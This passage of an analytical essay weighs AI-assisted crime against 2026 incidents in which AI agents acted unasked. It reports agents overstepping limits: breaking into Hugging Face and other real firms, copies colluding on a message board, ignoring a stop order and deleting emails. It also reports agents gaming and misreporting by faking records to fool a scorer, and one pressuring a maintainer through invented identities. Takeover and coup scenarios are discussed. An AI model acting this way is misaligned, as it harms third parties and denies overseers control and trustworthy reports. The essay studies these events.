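In an interview broadcast on 2 December, George Kurtz of CrowdStrike said that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, notes that nobody has independently verified his figures. "AI-assisted" could also cover both a criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a fraudulent email and one whose agents carry out the whole attack. Agents may therefore have carried out only a small share of the attacks,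 even if Kurtz's figure is right.

The detailed cases are not a fair sample either. Researchers learned about most of the attackers of 2026 because those attackers left files or control panels where others could find them. More careful attackers may be using agents just as much, with better results, but nobody would have their session records.

### What people supplied and what the agents supplied

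A person chose the aim in every one of these attacks, but what else people contributed varied a great deal.

| Attack | What people supplied | What AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | The targets, the system that ran the agents, and a few decisions in each campaign | Most of the tactical work, with some false reports of success |
| Extortion, 2025 | Standing instructions and the threat to publish | Break-ins, the choice of data, ransom amounts and notes |
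| 14 companies | Vague requests and a false explanation of their purpose | Technical knowledge, attack code and estimates of what the data was worth |
| Argentine health organisations | A plan of attack written in advance | One agent chose each next step from the plan, and another carried it out |
| Chinese-speaking attacker | More than 20 targets and two different set-ups | In one set-up an agent worked almost alone, and in the other it gave tasks to specialised agents |
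| Indonesian attacker | 819 borrowed instruction files and occasional urging | The choice and execution of the methods |
| Russian-speaking group | A seven-stage procedure and one command to start it | The choice of methods and the break-ins |
| 1,200 websites | A few sentences of instructions and about $5,000 | The search for weaknesses and the break-ins |
| South Korean banks | The choice of victims and the attempt to sell the data | Help with finding weaknesses, breaking in and looking for buyers |
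| Binance | Months of preparation, false recruiters and the theft itself | A route to two engineers' computers, through Binance's own tool |

Agents took over the technical work much sooner than the work of profiting from it. The man who broke into 14 companies has no known earnings, and the ARTEX campaign against cryptocurrency owners earned nothing. The 2025 extortionist got the most help with making money, since his agent set the ransoms and wrote the notes, but he still needed victims frightened enough to pay.

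## What have AI agents done that nobody asked for?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies and people whom nobody had told them to attack. This happened during tests of hacking skill, when the agents went beyond the practice target the testers had given them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to fetch a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents were told to use only that flaw and that any other route would count as a failure.

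Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reconstructed what the agents did and why.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, each in its own sandbox. It meant to isolate them from the internet and each other, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal server. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6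 Sol, which it sells to the public.

The attack then developed over five days:

1. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same server. It asked them for help by putting a message in the name of a folder. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
2. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began to look for ways to fool it.
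3. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet, which the agents had reached through previously unknown flaws in the shared server. It posted the passwords for the others.
4. On 11 July, agents used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to read its files and then to run their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in.
5. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

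About 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that were already on the board when the attack began.

This is the clearest evidence so far that copies of a model can misbehave together. It is also relevant to Karnofsky's scenario of AI systems overpowering humanity, which assumes that many copies would pursue one aim. The July agents had separate tasks and no instruction to cooperate, yet they divided the work and gave one another assignments. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents in approved settings, and this behavior seems to have carried over.

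### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

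OpenAI stresses the second motive, describing the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. The investigators' account fits the order of events better, since the agents could already calculate the flags before they turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI also acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many agents continued the attack days after they had the right flag. But the investigators had no time to check the 100 classifications in detail, and many agents had both motives.

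The agents could have stopped on the first night. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they would have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The agents' reasoning, which the investigators published in August, shows that they often knew they were outside their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A second hesitated for the same reason until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. In July, before this reasoning was published, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right about the intention.

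The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained a faked command or result. The fakes that the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, not a person.

### The damage in July

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and gained administrator access to several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and made some private data public. They also changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached the live service.

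The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in a user's account on another, unnamed service. Between 13 and 19 July they broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained access to passwords and keys for its cloud services. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

The agents did limited harm for intruders with this much access. Nobody has reported a ransom demand, a sale of data or deliberate destruction at Hugging Face. Their aim probably explains this, because an agent trying to pass a test has no use for a ransom. *D* in the formula for expected harm was therefore modest, although the agents' access would have allowed something much worse.

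### Why they went so far

Agents turned to the message board largely because some tasks were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also used the board more often the longer OpenAI let them work.

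The agents had learned some of these habits in earlier training. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website that had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. The automated training process rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents' first message board had appeared during training in May.

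OpenAI repeated the test using the different instructions and software that ordinary customers get in its commercial products, and found that the tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold. These were preliminary experiments by the company responsible for the incident. Even with a hundredfold reduction, some agents would still break in if enough of them faced the same situation.

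### Three companies that Anthropic's agents mistook for props

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in its own records and found six break-ins affecting three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April.

In these tests, Claude had to find data hidden on a made-up company's network. Claude was told that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it uses for its public products, but the models had their usual safety training.

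- **A company with the wrong name.** The made-up company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target and broke into the real company instead. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on every time.
- **A booby-trapped program.** Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public library that programmers use. To open an account there it needed an email address, and while trying to get one it looked for money to pay for a phone number, without success. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords Mythos 5 stole and used to get further in. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it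 was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.
- **A target found by searching.** An unreleased model couldn't reach its practice target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, it stopped.

Anthropic sees these incidents more as a failure in running the tests than as a failure of the models. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for much of what happened. An actor who fires a gun after being told it holds blanks makes a different kind of mistake from one who knows it is loaded. The argument is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after it knew the company was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

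Only the newest of the three models stopped. As Anthropic says, three separate incidents are too few to show a trend.

### Ten runs out of 122

The British case is harder to explain by a false belief about the internet, because the testers had deliberately connected the agents to it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in late July, in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

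In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and pressed one of them to approve the code, using several identities it had invented. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to strangers, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match.

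This agent tried to deceive people, whereas the July agents at OpenAI had tried to deceive a scoring program. AISI had not seen an agent do this in the real world without prompting before. The attempt failed because the reviewer refused the code, and because a member of the public who suspected a trick opened the code in a protected environment. AISI found no real harm, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

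AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

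### An emptied inbox

The tests all involved hacking, which most people never ask an AI agent to do. A case from February 2026 is closer to ordinary use. Summer Yue, who leads work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent to suggest changes to her email inbox and wait for approval. Instead, it erased hundreds of emails and carried on after she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to her computer and shut it down by hand, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026).

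The agent acted despite a clear instruction to wait, though nobody had given it an impossible task or told it that it was in a simulation. The harm was small and fell on the operator herself, but the same failure could do much more damage in an agent that handles a company's payments or a hospital's records.

### How often did it happen?

The tests include a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, which is missing for crime. Each share in this table is the number of runs with unsanctioned actions divided by the total number of runs.

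| Tests | Runs | Runs that counted | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | A break-in at a real organisation |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% | Any unsanctioned action on the internet |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | The same |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | The same |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | The same |
| OpenAI | Tens of thousands | About 700 | 3.5% at most | Joining the attack on Hugging Face |

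AISI's share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but much of the gap comes from what each counted. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic required access to a real organisation's systems. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's share would be at or near zero. AISI had also given every run internet access and a hard challenge.

The runs in two of the tests were not independent. OpenAI's 700 cases are effectively one event, since almost all of the agents joined after reading the same message board. One of AISI's agents left accounts and messages in public, and later agents found and used them. If agents can influence one another in this way, an average rate is a poor predictor of the next experiment, which may produce no incidents or several hundred.

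Anthropic's rate is about one run in 23,500, which would mean about 425 break-ins in ten million similar tasks. Most work that companies give to agents doesn't resemble a hacking test, so the real rate per task is presumably far lower. But that lower rate applies to many more tasks, and nobody has published a count of the tasks or the oversteps in ordinary use.

### Against the record of human-directed attacks

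People have carried out far more attacks than AI agents have made unasked. The tests led to break-ins at five known outside organisations: Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the three that Anthropic found. One Chinese-speaking criminal broke into more than 100 websites in about three weeks, and CrowdStrike saw 126 attacks by AI agents in most of October.

People also seem to have done much more damage with AI than agents have done unasked. The known losses from agents' unsanctioned actions are some private code and data, stolen passwords and a great deal of repair work. Thieves who directed agents took at least 600,000 credit card records in one series of attacks. CTV News cites an FBI figure that Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related scams in a year, and an IBM report that AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026. Both figures cover a much wider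 range of crime than attacks by AI agents, since a scammer may use AI only to imitate a voice.

The agents in AISI's test caused much less harm in total than criminals did, but they were much more likely to overstep than a person in a comparable job would be. One in twelve of AISI's runs went wrong, and a human security tester who attacked strangers that often would soon lose their clients. Anyone with a computer and some money could direct an agent against someone, but very few do. Nobody knows the share, but it must be far below one in twelve.

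The small total and the high rate are both easy to misread. The total is small partly because few agents have had both the skill and the opportunity, though agents are gaining more of each. The high rate comes from a few days of testing under conditions that the testers now regard as a mistake.

### What distorts the comparison

Criminals hide their attacks and many victims keep quiet, so the record of attacks by people is certainly incomplete, while AI developers have published detailed accounts of their own agents' failures, including the agents' private reasoning. A reader who judges by the amount of published detail would overestimate how much of the danger comes from agents doing things nobody asked for.

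But the record of unsanctioned actions also has gaps. Anthropic found its three cases only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Businesses have little reason to announce damage done by their own agents, and deleted emails rarely make the news unless they belong to someone like Yue.

Parties with a stake in the findings also helped produce the published accounts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the outside investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about,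 which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the opposite bias and wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe of the largest incident, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it. AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

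Unusual instructions probably distort the rates in the table more than anything else does. These agents were told to attack something, often had no legitimate way to succeed, and worked without the filters that customers' agents have. Those that believed they were in a simulation also had a reason to think no one could get hurt. None of this applies to an agent that books holidays, so it is likely to overstep seriously far less often than the agents in the table.

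### Is AI "just the tool"?

In August, CNN asked several security specialists about the incidents, in an article that CTV News republished. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that AI is "just the tool" and that "it's the humans that we need to watch out for."

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike agreed. He pointed out that the incidents took place under special test conditions, and said that nobody could open ChatGPT or Claude and have it accidentally break into the FBI. For him, people are the greater concern because they make the decisions, such as to spy on a government or cheat someone out of a fortune. (CrowdStrike also advised OpenAI on its investigation of the July attack.)

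Evidence from the laboratories mostly supports Meyers on the conditions. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked what its agents did, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The laboratories are judging their own products, but no one has documented a public chatbot breaking into a company unasked.

His point about decisions is weaker, because in these cases the agents chose targets that nobody had named. OpenAI had asked for an attack on a practice program, and its agents picked Hugging Face. AISI's agent selected two strangers by coincidence, and one of Anthropic's models went through 9,000 candidates. Agents can do this even when a criminal is in charge. Il Foglio describes an attack, observed by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, in which a model failed to exploit a weakness, assessed the target as low-value and looked for a better one without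 being asked.

Patrick Fussell of IBM took a position between the two views when he compared AI, in comments to CNN, to a genie whose master has to word each wish very carefully. The comparison fits Anthropic's tests, where the wording was wrong and the agents believed it, but not the July attack, where the instructions named the permitted method and the agents understood that they were breaking them.

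Il Foglio defends a version of Etzioni's view by treating accidents and attacks as the same thing. It argues that an agent obeys anyone who finds the right phrase, whether its owner or an intruder with a convincing story. This is a fair description of prompt injection, but in July it was other agents' phrases that persuaded hesitant agents to act, with no intruder behind them.

The test conditions are also less reassuring for outsiders than for customers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and ChatGPT's filters did nothing to protect it. The conditions differ from ordinary use, but developers routinely test their most capable models with safeguards off. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and people who run the open-weight ones will be able to leave the safeguards off permanently.

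Etzioni and Meyers are right that criminals cause most of the harm today, and a company with a limited budget should worry about them first. But they are wrong if they mean that someone with bad intentions is behind every attack. Arresting every criminal hacker in June would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Etzioni may agree, since he also called the incidents a "canary in the coal mine".

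## What restrains a person, and does it restrain an AI agent?

Nearly everyone who owns a computer could use it to hurt a stranger, but few people ever try, and almost nobody tries to kill thousands. Most people don't want to, and those who do may fear prison, need helpers who could refuse or go to the police, or lack the time and skill. Some of these restraints weaken when a person directs AI agents, and some hardly apply to an agent that does something nobody asked for.

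### Few people want a catastrophe

One reader of the online essay *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* thought that almost no ambitious, intelligent and methodical person had ever patiently tried to wipe out humanity. Another replied that such people had certainly tried to wipe out particular groups, though very few had succeeded. Lack of motive therefore seems to be a strong protection against human extinction, a weaker one against mass murder, and a poor one against theft, because theft is profitable.

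Directing AI agents can help people act on a motive they already have, though it doesn't give them a new one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Someone able to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the discipline to learn how to make one. AI could give that second person the ability.

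Deutsch's guess that about 80 people in the world are a serious danger to society shows how much this could matter. If one in 1,000 of them had the skill to cause a catastrophe, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.08, so there would usually be none. If AI raised the share to one in ten, there would be about eight, although nobody had become more malicious. (Both shares are invented.)

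An AI agent that acts unasked can cause harm without malice from anyone. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, but nobody had given it a hacking test.

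The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, discusses a more ordinary case. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

Agents also lack some of the motives that make people dangerous, such as debts and grudges, and an agent may have no aim left to pursue once its task ends. Developers train models to refuse harmful work, though only the newest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents stopped. But copies of a model may share the same dangerous fault, which is rare among people.

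### The chance of getting caught

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, suggests that people respond more to the likelihood of arrest than to the length of the sentence. Computer crime is hard to deter because arrest is so unlikely. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that only about 3 in 1,000 reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. The estimate is rough and old, and the true rate may be lower because many victims never report the crime.

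Agents let a criminal attack more victims, but each attack also gives the police another chance to catch him. If every attack carried an independent 0.3 per cent chance of arrest, someone who made ten attacks would run a risk of about 3 per cent, rising to about 97 per cent for someone who attacked 1,200 websites. Real risks aren't independent, because an attacker who hides well may do so every time, and one who lives in a country that won't extradite him may be safe after any number of attacks. Even so, a criminal who uses agents to attack hundreds of victims may leave far more evidence than one who attacks three.

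In 2026, South Korea made its first arrests in a large AI-assisted hacking case. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a gang that allegedly stole 8.2 million records from hospitals, universities, golf courses and other organisations between September 2025 and October 2026. The gang demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 victims, or about $7,200 each. The police used AI to sort through the evidence.

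A cybercrime gang used AI tools on 60 of its targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police began investigating in June, after a victim complained. They arrested six suspects between July and September and the alleged ringleader on 15 October. He reportedly began to use AI heavily in August, when arrests of his accomplices were probably under way, so if he knew about the arrests, they didn't stop him. The case shows that police can catch people who use AI when the suspects live within reach. We can infer little from it about hackers who work for a foreign government, since their employer is unlikely to prosecute them.

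Nobody can jail an AI agent. A provider can switch it off, but that threat could influence only an agent with aims that lasted beyond its task, and such an agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off. The July agents at OpenAI responded to the prospect of detection by looking for ways to fool the scorer. Punishment can still influence the companies and people who run agents, if the law allows it.

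### Helpers who may refuse or inform

A large crime usually needs several people, and any of them can back out or talk. Suppose that each helper has a 10 per cent chance of going to the police. A plot with 20 helpers then stays secret about 12 per cent of the time, while a plot with three does so about 73 per cent of the time. (The 10 per cent is invented, and real helpers influence one another.)

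Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, worked alone and sent bombs for 17 years before his brother recognised his writing and told the FBI. Groups can also suppress dissent. For a 2011 report on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed members in prison. The report describes how the cult's leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected.

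AI agents reduce the number of helpers a criminal needs. Anthropic thought the 2025 extortionist did work that would otherwise have taken a team. But the South Korean gang still recruited people on Telegram to phone its victims and press them to pay. AI that imitates voices could probably make these calls, which would leave fewer people for the police to find.

A model with safeguards may also refuse to help. The man who broke into 14 companies got most of his refusals when he tried to make money from the stolen data. But a criminal can lie to the model about his purpose or switch to an open-weight model without safeguards, and both are less risky than asking a second person to join a crime.

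When an agent acts without being asked, its possible helpers are often copies of itself. Copies with the same training are likely to accept the same bad argument, so they are a poor check on one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents raised doubts but rarely changed what they did. People are still a better check than copies. The agent that tried to plant malicious code during AISI's test failed partly because a human reviewer rejected it.

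### Time and skill

People with a motive and helpers can still fail if they lack the right skills. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its members failed to make an effective biological weapon, and at one point they sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo. Their gas attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

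Agents have weakened this restraint most for computer crime. After the attacks on South Korean banks, President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now use AI to hack easily "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The man who attacked Indonesian government sites fits that description, but the alleged ringleader of the arrested South Korean gang had worked as a penetration tester before he used much AI.

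The evidence is weaker for physical weapons, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices. Stronger models may change this, but a person would still have to obtain materials and handle them safely.

An agent that acts without being asked may already have the skill it needs, and it doesn't get bored. A person given an impossible test would probably have given up, but OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways to pass. An operator can limit this persistence by capping the time and money for each task.

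### The dispute over the worst outcome

Some people expect humans with AI to do the worst harm, and to do it sooner than autonomous agents would. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that AI could already drive events that cause a billion deaths. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, quotes Gates's view that no weapon has been as powerful as people with ill intent who use the latest AI tools. One reason to expect this danger first is that a person can supply the aim, the plan and the judgement about when to hide, so the model only has to be good at the work.

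In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. In the past, seizing power required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whose refusal often defeated the attempt. If AI systems could do their work and were loyal to one leader, that leader would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues also worry about systems with hidden loyalties and about a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

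This argument extends the one about helpers to a whole country, and the mechanism is plausible. It is much less clear how soon it could work, because AI systems would have to replace people in armies and ministries, where governments can still decide how much to automate.

Others fear an independent AI more, because it might do things that no person would want or could finish. Even a tyrant needs food, breathable air and usually some subjects, but an AI with bad aims might need none of these. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that gaining resources and preventing people from changing or stopping it could help a capable system achieve almost any long-term aim. A person's campaign also tends to end with arrest, exhaustion or death, while an AI's might continue on other machines.

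*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* applies this to AI no cleverer than people. It suggests that many fast copies with identical values could coordinate extraordinarily well and develop a technology that kills everyone, provided that they took over their own servers and had enough computing power. Its readers raised several objections:

- Many fast, perfectly coordinated copies would amount to a superintelligence, so the argument assumes much more than human-level ability.
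- The first AI systems at that level might run more slowly than people.
- They might also be less inclined to make long-term plans for power, since evolution favoured such planning in humans and training may not.
- An AI that wanted people out of its way might only need to wreck society, and have no hurry to kill the survivors.

The July attack supports one part of the essay's argument, because the copies coordinated without being instructed to. But they were working to pass a test, and the published records show no lasting plan to gain power.

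Amodei has also warned about AI acting on its own. In September he said that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). He knows more than most people about unreleased models, but this is a forecast, and he made it while arguing for slower development. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

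It is also possible to hold that the two dangers add up and that nobody has to rank them. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunction as separate categories of risk, and Amodei's essay covers both. If *a* is the chance of a catastrophe that people cause with AI, and *b* is the chance of one that an independent AI causes, and the two are unrelated, then

**chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)**

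If the two chances were 2 and 3 per cent, the total would be about 4.9 per cent, regardless of which was which. Someone who cares about the total has a reason to reduce both.

Ranking the two dangers still matters when a measure reduces one and increases the other. For example, allowing only a few companies to run the strongest models would keep those models from most criminals, but it would also give those companies the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. The two dangers can also overlap, since a person could deliberately give an agent a destructive aim and then lose control of it.

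### Who answers when nobody intended a break-in?

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't convict it or order it to pay. Responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it, but computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain make that difficult because they mostly depend on what a person intended.

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without permission and obtain information from it (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system chose to break in. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish think prosecutors could use a provision on reckless damage against a company that switched off a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks.

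That provision may not solve the problem. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would apparently still have to show that someone intended the access. OpenAI could answer that it meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he compared the attack to the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 and which spread out of control. An appeal court upheld the student's conviction in 1991, although he had not intended the damage. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the student deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI deliberately gave its agents hacking tasks.

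In June, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. His order affects which cases prosecutors pursue, but it can't remove the law's requirement of intent. Victims can also sue under the same act, and Cohen and colleagues see recklessness as a possible basis for a claim.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises similar difficulties, because the offence in section 1 requires a person to cause a computer to do something with the intention of gaining access they know is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intention seems to have been absent, and suggests that the law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a system that does harm.

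Section 3 covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer, and it includes "causing an act to be done", which might describe starting an agent. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) argues that the person must still know about the unauthorised act, and can be reckless only about its effects. Both law firms were writing in July about an attack in America, so no British court has tested their reading on these facts.

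A claim for compensation may be simpler. A victim could argue that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to contain its agent and so caused the loss. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrongdoing that it didn't know about, but HSF Kramer notes that nobody knows whether courts will extend this rule to AI agents. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would face the same uncertainty, though their loss was much smaller.

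In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro argues that companies can't excuse themselves by saying an AI acted on its own. He says a company that builds such a system, tests it with fewer safeguards and fails to contain it is accountable for each of those decisions. This is persuasive as a moral argument and as a basis for compensation, but it doesn't establish the intent that a criminal court would look for.

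### The American probe and the Australian inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer-protection law, which lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended a break-in. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before the subpoenas. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

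Australia has gone further towards changing its law. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed the notice to an address for public tip-offs, where staff found it the next day. OpenAI said it had no evidence of access to patients' records.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving agents that did things their users hadn't intended. Not all of these were necessarily break-ins, but the number is far larger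 than the handful of victims the developers described in the summer. A separate Senate inquiry asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* lists the main plans, including a safety regulator, independent checks of models and a duty to report security incidents quickly. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would then argue about the company's precautions instead of its intentions, which would close much of the gap that lawyers see in British and American law.

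None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The duty to report may matter as much as the new offence. If deterrence depends mainly on the chance of detection, heavy penalties will do little when only the company can discover what its agents did. Such penalties could even discourage the company from looking. A company that must report incidents and expects outsiders to check its records has less to gain from staying quiet.

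## Is an AI system easier to watch and stop than a person?

The main reason to think that an AI system is easier to watch than a person is that companies have records of their own agents. A burglar doesn't write down each step of a burglary, but every instruction to a hosted model and every answer from it passes through the provider's servers.

### What a provider can see and do

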